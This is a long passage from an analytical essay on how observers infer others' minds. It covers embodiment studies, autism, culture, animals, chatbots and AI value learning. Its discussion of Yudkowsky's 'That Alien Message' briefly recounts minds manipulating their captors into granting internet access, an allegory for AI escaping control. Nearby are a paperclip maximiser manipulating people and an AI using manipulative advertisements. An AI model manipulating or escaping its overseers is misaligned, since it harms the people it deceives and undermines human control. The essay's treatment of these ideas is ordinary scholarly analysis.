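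The participants without arms had trouble with arm actions only when the films showed dots. The full videos were so easy that both groups got nearly everything right, which could have hidden a small disadvantage. But the experiment with gradually lengthening clips was not too easy, and the enlarged group again did as well as the others. Both groups typically recognised an action after about 0.9 seconds.

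The participants without arms were at a disadvantage only with the dot films, which lasted five seconds but showed almost no detail of the body. They had no such disadvantage with the short clips, which were sparse in time but showed an ordinary-looking person in every frame. Vannuscorps and Caramazza suggest that people normally recognise an action by matching what they see to a stored description of it, which works quickly if the action looks familiar. When the match fails, an observer with arms could silently copy the movement. Copying would help her hold it in memory while she thinks, much as people repeat a phone number to themselves, and it might also remind her of something she does with her own arms. Earlier work found that people born without arms are worse at remembering hand postures, even for a few seconds, which supports the suggestion about memory.

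The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the dot films, the group without arms fell behind only on arm actions, and this pattern was clear (the data were 6.8 times more likely if the groups really differed in this way). But comparing the two groups on arm actions alone gave a ratio of only 1.6, which is very weak evidence. The eight participants also varied a lot in their bodies and scores. One had working hands attached just below her shoulders and another had short arms with hands, so they may have been able to copy some of the movements. Someone who has never fished or played the violin may also know less about what these activities look like, regardless of any difference in simulation. Vannuscorps and Caramazza suggest that familiarity may explain some of the variation in scores.

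People with spinal cord injuries provide a comparison, since they once moved the limbs that they can no longer use. They too are less sensitive to human movement in point-light films. But *Embodying functionally relevant action sounds in patients with spinal cord injury* found that paraplegic patients recognised the sounds of leg actions as well as able-bodied people did. A sound is also a sparse cue, so having less information does not by itself increase an observer's need for a working limb. That need may depend on whether the observer has encountered that kind of cue before, and almost nobody sees point-light figures outside a laboratory.

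Having arms seems to help people recognize arm actions when the evidence is sparse and unfamiliar. But participants without typical arms still named half of the arm actions from dots, and they could hardly have done that by guessing, since they had no list of answers to choose from.

### Faces that cannot move

Similar theories hold that people recognise a facial expression by covertly making it themselves. In 2010 Rives Bogart and Matsumoto tested this by showing photographs of faces to 37 people with Moebius syndrome, a rare condition that causes facial paralysis from birth, and 37 people without it. Participants chose from a list of seven emotions, and the two groups did about equally well. Defenders of simulation replied that participants had unlimited time to label clear photographs, so the task may have been too easy to reveal a mild difficulty.

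Smaller studies had found difficulties in recognising expressions, but they are hard to interpret because Moebius syndrome often affects eyesight and visual perception too. In a 2013 study by Bate and colleagues, five of six participants did poorly on at least one of three tests of recognising facial expressions. Those five also had trouble recognising people from their faces, or did poorly on tests of basic vision and object recognition. The sixth had none of these problems and recognised expressions about as well as the comparison group.

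*Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* (2020) used harder tests. Eleven people with Moebius syndrome had to identify expressions shown for 150 milliseconds or for a second, expressions at reduced intensity, and complex states such as scepticism from the eyes alone. They also had to tell genuine smiles from fake ones. The study counted a score as normal if it was no more than 0.85 standard deviations below the average of 25 highly educated young adults. Two of the eleven scored in the normal range on all five tests.

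If scores follow a bell curve, about 80% of ordinary people would pass any one test, and if the tests were unrelated, only a third would pass all five (.80⁵ ≈ .33). Two successes in eleven isn't reliably lower than that. The two successful participants weren't less paralysed than the rest, and one was among the most severely affected. They could make a few tiny movements, but these were much the same whichever expression they tried to imitate, and viewers could not tell the expressions apart. The two participants show that someone can be very good at reading faces without being able to move her own, but not that facial paralysis makes no difference on average.

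Japee and colleagues (2023) found in *Inability to move one's face dampens facial expression perception* that people with Moebius syndrome were, on average, less efficient than matched participants at extracting emotion from faces. They used sensitive detection tasks with faces and bodies, both still and moving. The participants with Moebius syndrome coped with difficult perceptual control tasks and with emotions expressed by the body. Their results with bodies make a general visual problem a less likely explanation than it was in the earlier studies. Japee and colleagues attribute the difference to a lack of facial mimicry and of experience in moving the face. It may also have social causes, since people probably react differently to a child whose face doesn't move, and the child may get less practice exchanging expressions.

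Both sets of findings can be true if mimicry helps modestly and some people can do without it. People with Moebius syndrome may also recognize expressions using a different brain pathway. Sessa and colleagues (2022), in *Degenerate pathway for processing smile and other emotional expressions in congenital facial palsy*, recorded electrical activity in the brain while people discriminated between expressions. Participants without the syndrome appeared to use a pathway that includes premotor areas, while those with it appeared to use a different one. Sessa and colleagues take this as evidence that people normally simulate expressions.

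In the 2020 study, the two successful participants confused the same emotions as the comparison group did. This is weak evidence that they used the same method to read faces, because fear and surprise look alike whichever method a person uses.

The reply that paralysed people may read faces by another route defends the claim that people ordinarily read faces by simulating them, but weakens the claim that they have to. If a paralysed person's brain can learn to read faces another way, then reading faces does not require a face that moves. That person still has a human brain, human emotions and years of experience with people, so we can infer little from this case about observers who lack those too.

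### Feelings that the observer lacks

An observer may also lack the emotion she has to recognise. Goldman and Sripada (2005) based a case for simulation on paired deficits, in which a patient loses the ability both to feel an emotion and to recognise it in others' faces. The best-known example is S.M., a woman who lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain to a rare disease. She hardly feels fear, and Adolphs and colleagues reported in 1994 that she was very poor at recognising it in faces. In 2000 Calder and colleagues described N.K., a man with damage to the insula and nearby structures, who had trouble recognising disgust in faces and voices and felt less disgust than other people. One would expect such paired deficits if people recognise an emotion by briefly having it.

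Later work on S.M. weakened the argument. Adolphs and colleagues found in 2005 that she did not look at people's eyes, which are especially informative about fear. When they told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear normally, though the improvement lasted only as long as the instruction. Looking at the eyes had not restored her feeling of fear, so she had been missing evidence that she could interpret without that feeling. N.K.'s case is harder to dismiss, but a single patient whose damage extends beyond one structure can't show that the loss of feeling caused the loss of recognition.

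Adolphs and colleagues (2000) studied 108 patients with brain damage and found that difficulty recognising facial expressions was linked to damage in areas that represent the feeling of one's own body, especially on the right side of the brain, but not to damage in motor areas. They suggested that people recognise an emotion partly by generating an image of how it would feel.

People born unable to feel pain are the nearest equivalent to people born without arms. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) compared twelve pain-insensitive patients with ordinary participants. The patients judged the intensity of pain from facial expressions about as well as the others. But when they watched videos of injuries in which the victim showed no visible or audible reaction, and had to infer the pain from the event itself, they rated it lower than the others did. Patients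 with more empathy gave higher ratings, which suggests that other emotional resources can partly make up for never having felt pain.

As with the dot films, the observers do as well as anyone when the evidence is plentiful or familiar, and fall short when they have to fill in more themselves. A theory-theorist can explain the pain study equally well. Someone who has never felt pain has had fewer chances to learn which injuries hurt most, and she needs that knowledge when she can't see a wince. On either account, an observer may miss something because she has never had the feeling.

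### Movements are not decisions

None of these studies tests the procedure that Gordon and Goldman described. People without arms can't covertly play the violin, but they want things, form beliefs and make decisions as other people do. An observer born without arms who sees a man reach for a glass can still pretend to be thirsty and work out what he will do next. Other researchers found that when such observers watch hand actions, they activate brain regions that control their own feet and mouths, which they use for many things that others do by hand. Vannuscorps and Caramazza think this happens after the observer has recognised the action, so it can't explain how she recognised it. But the finding fits the idea that she shares the goals other people pursue with their hands.

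An observer who lacks the machinery for making decisions would be difficult to find. Somebody who could not weigh beliefs and desires could not follow the experimenter's instructions, and brain damage that disturbs decision-making tends to disturb memory or attention as well. The practical alternative is to study people whose decisions are flawed in a known way, as Baker and colleagues proposed for mazes. Suppose some people habitually overlook shortcuts that involve turning back. If they read others by simulating them, they should also overlook such shortcuts when judging where somebody else is going, and so misread a person who takes one.

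Even this would not be conclusive. People watch themselves more than anyone else, so a person's theory of how people plan may be largely a theory of their own planning, with the same flaws. To tell whether people use such a theory or run their own planning, an experimenter could teach participants about their own blind spot without removing it. If they then allowed for it when reading others but still made the mistake themselves, they would be using what they know about planning and not simply running their own.

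## What happens when the observer and the observed are unlike?

Most observers who differ from the person they are reading, whether in body, emotions or general design, have also seen much less of such people. If they read that person badly, the cause could be the difference or the lack of familiarity. Observers born without arms are an exception, because they grow up among people who have arms and see them reach for things every day.

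The two explanations make different predictions when a small group lives among a large one. If likeness matters, members of each group should read their own kind best. If familiarity matters, members of the small group should read both kinds about equally well, because they live among both, while members of the large group should have trouble reading the small one.

### Triangles moved by autistic people

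Researchers can compare these predictions by studying autistic and non-autistic people. Clinicians diagnose autism partly from difficulties in social communication, and autistic people have usually given fewer or less fitting descriptions of mental states when watching Frith and Happé's animated triangles. But a non-autistic designer made those films. In *Interaction takes two*, Edey, Cook and colleagues (2016) asked whether non-autistic people would have similar trouble with films made by autistic people.

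Sixteen autistic and 15 non-autistic adults made new films by sliding magnets under a table to move two cardboard triangles. Each person acted out coaxing, mocking, seducing and surprising for about 30 seconds. The researchers measured speed, acceleration and jerk, which is how quickly the acceleration changes. The autistic animators' movements had more jerk on average, but the groups did not differ reliably in speed or acceleration.

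Some months later, 24 non-autistic and 22 autistic adults watched 48 of the films. Some of these judges had also made films, but nobody saw their own. After each film they rated from 1 to 50 how well it showed each of the four mental states. Their score was the rating for the right word minus the average rating for the other three, so someone who saw no difference between the words would get 0 and a perfect judge would get 49. The averages and differences that Edey and colleagues report imply roughly these scores:

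| Who judged | Films by non-autistic people | Films by autistic people |
|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic judges | 8.4 | 5.5 |
| Autistic judges | 5.9 | 5.4 |

Non-autistic judges scored about a third lower when the animator was autistic. Autistic judges scored about the same on films by autistic and non-autistic people. Familiarity predicts this pattern, but the difference between the two groups of judges was only just significant (p = .048).

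Autistic and non-autistic judges scored almost the same on the autistic animators' films. Davis and Crompton (2021), in *What do new findings about social interaction in autistic adults mean*, nevertheless cite the result as evidence that non-autistic people are worse than autistic people at interpreting autistic people's mental states.

The autistic animators had not misunderstood the words. Before making each film, animators described what they planned to do, and another 24 non-autistic people judged some of these descriptions. The autistic animators' descriptions scored 22 points and the non-autistic animators' scored 21, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups also used jerkier movements for mocking than for coaxing. So the difficulty arose somewhere between the animator's idea and the viewer's interpretation of the movement. The descriptions also scored far higher than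 any of the films, which shows how much of an idea is lost when people can express it only by moving triangles.

Edey and colleagues suggest two reasons why autistic judges had no advantage with their own group. Autistic people have spent their lives watching non-autistic people as well as moving in their own way, so they may be used to both kinds of movement. Alternatively, autistic people may move so differently from one another that one person's movements are a poor guide to another's. The researchers propose testing non-autistic people who have a lot of experience with autistic people, such as, presumably, parents or teachers. If familiarity explains the gap, it should be smaller for these people.

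### Does it help to move alike?

Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults*, repeated the experiment with 49 adults in Britain and 48 in Japan, about half of them autistic in each country. Participants moved the triangles on a touchscreen to make a film of each of six words, three involving mental states (arguing, surprising and teasing) and three involving only actions (following, searching and dancing). Each participant later rated 144 films by others on a scale up to 100.

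On the mental-state words, British non-autistic viewers scored about 7 points lower when an autistic person had made the film, with a plausible range from 16 points lower to 1 point higher. Across all six words, the drop was clearer, at about 9 points, and the researchers count this as a replication of the 2016 result. But British autistic viewers also scored about 4 points lower on films by autistic people, with a plausible range from 14 points lower to 6 points higher, so these films may have been somewhat harder for everybody. The gap was also much the same for following and dancing as for teasing, so it may have to do with recognising movements in general and not mental states in particular.

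Every viewer had also made films, so Schuster and colleagues could compare each viewer's movements with the animator's. In Britain, viewers did slightly better when the jerk in a film was close to the jerk in their own film of the same word. When the difference was one standard deviation larger, they scored about 2 points lower. This held for both autistic and non-autistic viewers.

The finding fits the theory that people use their own movements as a model for other people's, but the movements most like their own are also the ones they have watched most, so familiarity could explain it too. Two people who give "teasing" a similar amount of jerk may also share an idea of what teasing looks like.

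This time, autistic animators did not move with more jerk on average than non-autistic animators, but in Britain they varied more among themselves. If this variation is the source of the difficulty, knowing one autistic person well may be little help in reading another, even for someone who is autistic.

### The double empathy problem

In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton argued that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, and that researchers had wrongly blamed autistic people alone. He called this the double empathy problem. *The social self*, a review of how people combine signals in conversation, quotes his definition. On this account, misunderstanding can happen between any two people but is more likely between "people of very differing dispositions". According to the dialectical misattunement hypothesis, which Davis and Crompton also describe, small misunderstandings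 accumulate over a lifetime, so that two groups' ways of communicating drift further apart.

Milton's idea matters for diagnosis. Edey and colleagues point out that a clinician who watches someone's behaviour to diagnose autism may record a lack of social expression when she has only failed to recognise it.

One way to test the idea is a diffusion chain, in which the first person hears something and passes it on to the second, who passes it on to the third, and the researchers count how much survives. Crompton, Ropar and colleagues (2020) compared chains of autistic people, chains of non-autistic people and mixed chains in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*. Autistic people passed on information to each other as well as non-autistic people did, while the mixed chains lost more and their members reported less rapport.

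A larger study, *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, repeated and extended this experiment with 311 people. It was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan in principle before the results existed, which makes it harder to report only the analyses that worked. This time the mixed chains passed on information as well as the others. Non-autistic chains reported the highest rapport, and rapport improved when participants knew the diagnoses of the people in their chain. The researchers suggest that more varied participants and changes in method may explain why the earlier finding did not recur.

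Evidence about enjoyment is more favourable to Milton. In *Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults* (2025), Foster, Ackerman and colleagues put 143 adults into groups of four and gave them five minutes to build a tower. All-autistic groups found the task friendlier and more enjoyable than mixed groups did. But people can enjoy each other's company without reading each other accurately.

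Livingston and colleagues (2024), in *The double empathy problem*, argue that Milton's idea is poorly defined and that researchers confuse it with many others. In *Do we have more empathy for people who are similar to us*, published in The Conversation, they also criticize work on it for concentrating on autism and neglecting other differences, such as gender. Bollen and van Grunsven, in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, reply that it is an urgently needed alternative to fallacies and injustices in mainstream autism research. The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because Milton's idea can be a good correction to testing only autistic people and still be too vague to predict how well any particular pair will understand each other.

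The most important prediction here is that two autistic people should read each other especially well, but autistic viewers had no such advantage in either triangle study. *All the workplace is a stage* offers an explanation that has little to do with how people's minds are built. Autistic people at work know what the non-autistic majority expects, judge conversations by those expectations and try to meet them, even when talking to each other. Two autistic colleagues may therefore both be acting to suit people who are not in the conversation.

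Some differences between the groups are differences in manner that anyone could learn to interpret. *Consistently longer silent gaps in autistic speaker pairs across three conversational contexts* reports that autistic pairs leave longer silences between turns, though pairs vary a great deal, and warns against treating such a difference as a difficulty in communicating. Someone used to quick replies might take a long pause for boredom, but learn not to after a few weeks of working with people who pause.

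### Other cultures

People from different cultures have much the same bodies and, as far as anyone knows, much the same capacity for emotion. They differ mainly in what they have learned, so any difficulty they have in reading each other is good evidence that familiarity matters.

In 2002 Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady, who also worked on the thin-slice experiments, combined 97 studies of how well people recognise emotions across cultures. People everywhere did better than chance, but they were about nine percentage points more accurate when the person expressing the emotion came from their own national, ethnic or regional group. This in-group advantage was smaller between groups that had more contact with each other. Members of minorities also read the majority better than the majority read them, much as autistic judges understood films by non-autistic people better than a theory based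 only on similarity would predict.

The psychologist David Matsumoto objected to the design of many of these studies. He argued that showing an in-group advantage requires every group to judge every other group's expressions, and the expressions must be equivalent. Otherwise one group's photographs might be clearer. Elfenbein and Ambady answered that making the expressions identical removes the small cultural differences in expression that may produce the advantage. Both points seem partly right, and together they make it hard to say how large the advantage is.

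Goals may travel between cultures more easily than emotions. The Shuar villagers read the German players' movements about as well as other Germans did.

Schuster and colleagues also compared Britain and Japan. They expected Japanese non-autistic viewers to struggle with films by Japanese autistic people, as their British counterparts had with films by British autistic people. They found no sign of this, and the estimated difference was 0.2 points. Similarity in jerk made no difference in Japan either, and Japanese viewers scored about 8 points higher than British viewers overall.

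British autistic viewers also did about 8 points better with films by Japanese autistic people than with films by British autistic people. These viewers had spent an average of 93% of their lives in Britain, so we wouldn't expect this result from either similarity or familiarity. The simplest explanation is that the Japanese films were clearer.

Schuster and colleagues consider several possible reasons for this. Japanese autistic adults may have copied the movements they thought others would make, because conformity matters more in Japan, although surveys have found less deliberate hiding of autistic traits there than in many Western countries. Japanese people may also have more practice with this kind of task. They grow up with animated films, mascots and everyday objects drawn with faces, so a triangle with a personality may seem less odd to them. These explanations are guesses, and most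 of the comparisons between countries were unplanned, but the researchers think the triangle test probably does not measure quite the same thing in both places.

### Monkeys, chickens and guilty dogs

Animals differ from people in body, and perhaps in which emotions they have, yet people can tell something about an animal's state from a single call. Schwartz and Gouzoules (2022), in *Humans read emotional arousal in monkey vocalizations*, played people pairs of calls by young rhesus macaques and asked which animal was more worked up. Their independent evidence of the answer was the monkey's stress hormone levels for coos and the severity of the attack it was suffering for screams. Both the 113 listeners with no experience of macaques and the 12 who worked with macaques chose correctly more often than chance.

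The evidence from macaques seems to favour likeness, because they are our relatives, but Filippi and colleagues found in 2017 that people could pick out the more aroused call in nine species, including frogs and reptiles, whether the listeners' native language was English, German or Mandarin. *Humans can identify reward-related call types of chickens* extends the evidence to hens' food-related calls, although birds produce sound with a syrinx at the base of the windpipe instead of a larynx.

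*Age, empathy, familiarity, domestication and call features enhance human perception* explains that vertebrates, including humans, have kept much the same stress system and way of producing sound. When an animal becomes excited, its muscles tighten, which changes the flow of air and so the sound. This shared mechanism explains why the calls of so many species vary in the same way. It doesn't show that a listener needs a larynx or a stress system to understand them.

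A listener could instead use a rule like the one proposed by the biologist Eugene Morton, which *Human Novelty Response to Emotional Animal Vocalizations* summarises: mammals tend to make low, harsh sounds when aggressive and high, pure ones when afraid or friendly. A program with a microphone could apply this rule without ever having been afraid. But the rule describes fearful and friendly sounds the same way, so to tell them apart, the listener needs to know more about the species or see what is happening.

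Experience seems to help. The title of *Age, empathy, familiarity, domestication and call features* suggests that people read animals better if they are familiar with them, and that domestication helps too. Domestic animals are not built noticeably more like us than their wild relatives, so similarity can't easily explain that advantage. People may have heard more of the domestic animals, or generations of breeding may have made their calls easier for people to understand. The 12 macaque workers are too few to show how much experience adds.

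People can misread even animals they know well. Many dog owners say they know when their dog has misbehaved because it looks guilty, lowering its head and avoiding their eyes. In 2009 Alexandra Horowitz tested this with 14 dogs. Each owner told the dog not to eat a treat and left the room. Horowitz varied whether the dog had a chance to eat the treat and what the owner knew about it on returning. Dogs that had eaten the treat looked no guiltier than dogs that had not. Dogs looked guiltier when their owners scolded them, and scolding had a stronger effect on dogs that had obeyed.

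The owners knew their dogs very well and had learned, correctly, that the look tends to go with a chewed shoe, but that is because a chewed shoe also goes with a cross owner. Their reading would have predicted the dog's behaviour well enough in daily life that they had no occasion to correct it. They explained the look using what they knew of people, whose lowered eyes often do mean guilt. Horowitz's experiment shows that this expression is a poor sign of guilt in dogs, not that dogs never feel guilty.

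### Why people read feelings into chatbots

Chatbots don't have a body like ours or a shared evolutionary history with us, yet people attribute feelings to them more readily than to frogs. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's simple program ELIZA already gave people the impression that it understood them, and researchers still call the tendency to read too much into a program the ELIZA effect.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews explanations for anthropomorphism. Our own mind is the most readily available model of a mind, so we use it when something behaves in a complicated way. Natural selection may also have made us quick to see intentions, because missing a predator can be fatal, while mistaking a rustling bush for one wastes only a little time. Grammar also encourages the habit, because a sentence beginning "ChatGPT says" makes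 the program sound like a speaker who means something.

Language is a particularly strong cue. Descartes thought only a being with reason could use words appropriately in any situation, and until recently only people could. Freire and colleagues suggest the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind behind fluent text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Knowing that a program wrote the text may not dispel the impression.

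Bayes' rule shows how a cue that works with people can fail with a machine. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to write "I feel lonely tonight" when she is lonely as when she isn't. A reader who starts with even odds becomes about 95% sure that she is lonely after reading the sentence. A chatbot trained on an enormous number of sentences by lonely people can produce a similar one at a suitable moment whether or not it feels anything. If the sentence is equally likely in both cases, it should not change the reader's opinion. He is misled because he still uses the factor of 20 that he learned from people.

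This is an odd failure of familiarity, because the reader has plenty of experience with the cue, but all of it came from a different sort of source. His mistake doesn't prove that the chatbot has no feelings, and Freire and colleagues say that some psychological descriptions of AI systems may be right.

Currie (2026), in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, goes further and argues that nobody can empathise with ChatGPT, because the attempt fails on each of three standard accounts of empathy. If empathy means sharing or making sense of another's emotion, ChatGPT has no emotions. If it means understanding what another values in the way they value it, ChatGPT values nothing. If it means grasping another's beliefs, ChatGPT has none, because it takes no attitude towards the truth of the sentences it produces.

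To illustrate the second account, she imagines Sarah, an environmental activist choosing between staying with her community on the Californian coast and leaving to study law. We have to know that Sarah values education and justice, and also see why this particular beach and these neighbours make leaving a loss for her. Currie argues that ChatGPT has no such attachments.

For the third account, Currie borrows the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's idea that believing something takes more than being ready to say it. A father who says that his children's happiness matters more than their marks, but sulks over every B, doesn't fully believe it. Currie denies that a chatbot believes something just because it always gives the same answer to a question, since its related behaviour would have to fit that answer too.

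Most of the argument depends on the premise that ChatGPT has no emotions, values or beliefs. Currie supports this mainly by describing ChatGPT as a predictor of words from statistical associations, and she concedes that researchers still disagree about whether such a system has a model of the world. She also treats ChatGPT's testimony unevenly, mentioning its report that it does not act out of love but giving no weight to its reports that point the other way. Schwitzgebel's standard could be harder to dismiss for AI systems that carry out long tasks, since they leave a record of what they do to compare with what they say.

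Currie accepts that we can empathise with characters in novels, who have no feelings, because the author has given them traits and desires that we can imagine. Someone could then empathise with a character that a chatbot is playing, in the same sense and with the same limits. Their reading of the character could be right or wrong without being right or wrong about the machine.

If Currie's premise is true, chatbots are more like Heider and Simmel's cardboard triangles, which have no motives to get right, than like the far end of a series that runs through autistic people, foreigners and monkeys. If it is false, people may be responding to feelings a chatbot doesn't have while missing something it does have. Either way, practice alone is unlikely to help. Edey's judges could have learned from their mistakes if someone had told them which word the animator was acting out, and Horowitz knew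 which dogs had eaten the treat. Nobody has a comparable record of what a chatbot feels, so its users can talk to it for years without finding out whether they have read it correctly.

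## Could a reasoner unlike us infer human goals and feelings from the evidence alone?

An AI system has no human body or childhood and may have no emotions, so it can't understand a person simply by asking what it would do in their place. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2008 that this kind of difference matters a great deal. A few months later he explained why it might not stop a machine from inferring human goals and feelings.

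### Your own brain as a ready-made hypothesis

In *Humans in Funny Suits*, Yudkowsky starts from how complicated brains are. You don't predict what a friend will do neuron by neuron, and you couldn't write a program that predicts it as well as you do. He thinks an equally complex system that was not like you would take "scientific lifetimes" to unravel. In *Sympathetic Minds*, he argues that scientists could observe such a system and its parts and try to build a theory from scratch, as people did with gravity, but they would die before anyone thought of a good one.

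People can understand and predict each other because their brains are very similar. To predict what an angry man will do, you evoke a faint version of his anger in yourself, imagine holding his beliefs, and notice what you feel inclined to do. Yudkowsky calls this "empathic inference". It closely resembles the simulation that Gordon and Goldman describe, but Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that humans have no other way to understand anything as complicated as another person's brain.

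He also explains why human brains are alike. In a sexually reproducing species, every child combines the genes of two parents. If the parents carried instructions for different complicated organs, the halves would not fit together, so the whole species has to share one basic design. Our ancestors never had to understand in detail a mind with a different design.

Empathic inference therefore fails when the other mind has emotions the observer has never felt, or lacks emotions she would feel in its place. She can't feel an unfamiliar emotion by trying, any more than she can make her visual cortex see in four dimensions. An alien with no sense of humour could watch a Marx Brothers film without understanding what was going on or why anyone would want to watch it.

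The argument that reading a mind takes a similar mind is strongest for things like humour. It is weaker for goals, because an observer doesn't have to understand a brain to see that a circle going round a wall is trying to reach the other side. One of Yudkowsky's own examples also suggests that empathy isn't always necessary. Natural selection builds complicated machines without feeling anything, and biologists kept misunderstanding it because they imagined what they would do in its place. They stopped only when they had overwhelming experimental evidence and clear mathematics. So people did learn, within decades, to predict something that works nothing like them, though natural selection is much simpler than a brain.

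In *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky adds that empathy is a human way of predicting minds and not the only possible one. Brains rewire slowly, so someone who walks into a dark room can't use the visual part of her brain for hearing until she comes out, whereas a computer can reassign its resources at once. An AI would therefore not need to put itself into a state like the person's. It could run a separate model of him, with different algorithms if those suited a human better. Yudkowsky imagines a machine whose only aim is to make paperclips. It might study people as we would study a machine with levers, learning which treatment makes them helpful and smiling when that worked, without feeling anything itself.

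This explains how an AI could use a model of a person without being like that person, but not where it would get the model. The scientists in the first argument were stuck because they couldn't think of a good hypothesis, and spare computing power wouldn't help an AI find one unless it could search much faster or better than they could.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky had already described such a search in *That Alien Message*, a short story from 2008. The stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern of bright and dim. On this Earth the average IQ is 140, and most of the world's best minds start work on the pattern. After about seven weeks they have 4,194,304 bits, which encode a picture. Ten years later a second picture arrives, then a third. The scientists work out that the pictures show objects in a five-dimensional space, and then how those objects move. To guard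 against theories that merely fit the data, they give bright students only the first 32 rows of a picture and check the students' predictions for the other 224.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very inefficient use of what he observed. He says a powerful enough reasoner watching through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. Two frames are enough to show that the apple is moving, and a third shows whether it is speeding up. He accepts that one bit of evidence can't, on average, rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and that it gives no information about anything it isn't correlated with. But he thinks this limit is far beyond anything people have achieved.

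The story is fiction, so it can't show that anyone could do this, but it answers one step of the first argument. A system that could do a thousand scientific lifetimes of thinking in an afternoon would not run out of time. Speed also makes the evidence look sparser than it is. The aliens live so slowly that half a billion human years take three of their days. They think the humans learned the aliens' psychology and talked them into giving internet access in half an hour, which is about 3.5 million human years.

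The humans in the story also learn physics much sooner than psychology. Within about twenty years, they use three pictures to develop a good theory of how the objects move. They begin to guess how the aliens think only after thousands of years of pictures, when the aliens appear on screen and try to teach them the word "rock". They work out how the aliens probably evolved, but need a long exchange of messages to learn how to manipulate the aliens.

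It is plausible that a reasoner would infer physics before human psychology. Yudkowsky's claim about the apple depends on the laws of physics being fairly simple, so that a reasoner who tries simple hypotheses first will reach them early. Human psychology, however, came from a long evolutionary history that could have gone differently. A reasoner could not tell from three frames of a falling apple whether people laugh at the Marx Brothers, unless the frames included something people had made.

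Human wants may be less complicated than they look, though. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) notes that people care about far more than their actions reveal, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample. He argues that values have a rational structure in which some generate others, so a Bayesian model of a person can infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. For example, if a mother cares about her daughter's health and believes that smoke damages it, she probably wants a smoke-free home, even if nobody has seen her ask a guest to put out a cigarette. How much this method can infer depends on how many of our values follow from others, and it would help less with something like a sense of humour.

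### Behaviour that fits any goal

Yudkowsky's scientists lacked time and ideas, and a bigger, faster reasoner could have more of both. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found an obstacle that would remain even with unlimited evidence. They give the observer complete knowledge of a person's policy, meaning what he would do in every possible situation. She must then split this policy into a reward function R, which gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. A pair fits the person if

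p(R) = π,

where π is his policy.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. So any behaviour is compatible with any wants.

Suppose that an agent on a line keeps walking left, towards A. Three very different explanations fit:

| What the agent wants | How it chooses its steps |
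|---|---|
| To reach A | It takes the step that serves its wants best |
| To get away from A | It takes the step that serves its wants worst |
| Nothing | It walks left regardless |

Watching for longer doesn't help. If the experimenter builds a wall, an agent that wants to reach A walks round it. So does an agent that wants to escape from A but always picks the worst way of doing so, and so does a third agent that has "walk round walls" in its list of things to do.

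The proof uses more general versions of these pairs, which work for any behaviour. In the first, the person wants to do exactly what he does, so a man who locks himself out of his house in the rain wanted to stand in the rain. In the second, he wants the reverse of what he does and always fails. In the third, he wants nothing, and his planner produces the behaviour anyway. Armstrong's *practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* describes these as being always fully rational, being always fully anti-rational, and having no preferences.

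Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour already knew of two kinds of ambiguity, one harmless and one fixable. The harmless one is scale, since doubling all the rewards doesn't change which action is best. The fixable one arises when an observer sees too few situations, and she can resolve it by watching a perfectly rational agent in more of them. The new ambiguity comes from not knowing how rational the agent is, and no number of situations will remove it.

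Inferring goals correctly matters to anyone who wants to help. Suppose a walker wants to reach either A or B, and a helper can carry him to either place or leave him alone. Reaching the place he wants is worth 1 to him, reaching the other is worth −1, and being left alone is worth 0. If the helper guesses wrong, the walker ends up 2 points worse off than he could have been. If the helper does nothing, he ends up 1 point worse off, whichever place he prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result of this kind, that whatever the helper does, some possible set of wants makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

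They also describe a case closer to ordinary life. An AI system shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products and concludes that they like the products. Another observer could agree about every purchase and still conclude that the advertisements had overridden what people wanted.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several explanations fit the evidence, people usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. A reasoner like the one in Yudkowsky's story would halve an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit of length.

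No pair of planner and reward function that fits a person's behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, because a program can reproduce the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function. The three pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate are almost as simple as the behaviour, since each consists of the program for the behaviour plus a few extra lines, such as "ignore what the person wants and do this".

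A similar problem affects otherwise sensible explanations. If we take any pair and reverse both what the person wants and the planner, so that it aims for the worst result instead of the best, the behaviour stays the same and the program is about as long. This happens with the noisy planner in the maze studies because the probability of an action depended on β multiplied by the action's value, and the product doesn't change if both change sign. Baker and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that β was positive, meaning that the alien was at least somewhat better than chance at getting what it wanted.

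Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest possible. To conclude that Occam's razor favours these pairs, they must also show that the reasonable pair, the one people would accept as a fair account of someone's wants and failings, is clearly more complicated. They offer this only as a conjecture, and some of their reasons for it are weak. One draws on an experiment in which people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account would have to include how strong this effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. These details make the reasonable pair complicated, but a degenerate pair must include them too if it is to reproduce the same behaviour.

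The shortest way to produce a person's behaviour might even start from his real wants and flaws. The degenerate pairs would then consist of the reasonable pair plus a few extra lines. If those lines took 20 bits, the prior would favour the reasonable pair by about a million to one. Similarly, a single law listing everything that ever happens would fit the evidence in physics perfectly, but physicists have no reason to worry about it because the list is so much longer than the laws of nature.

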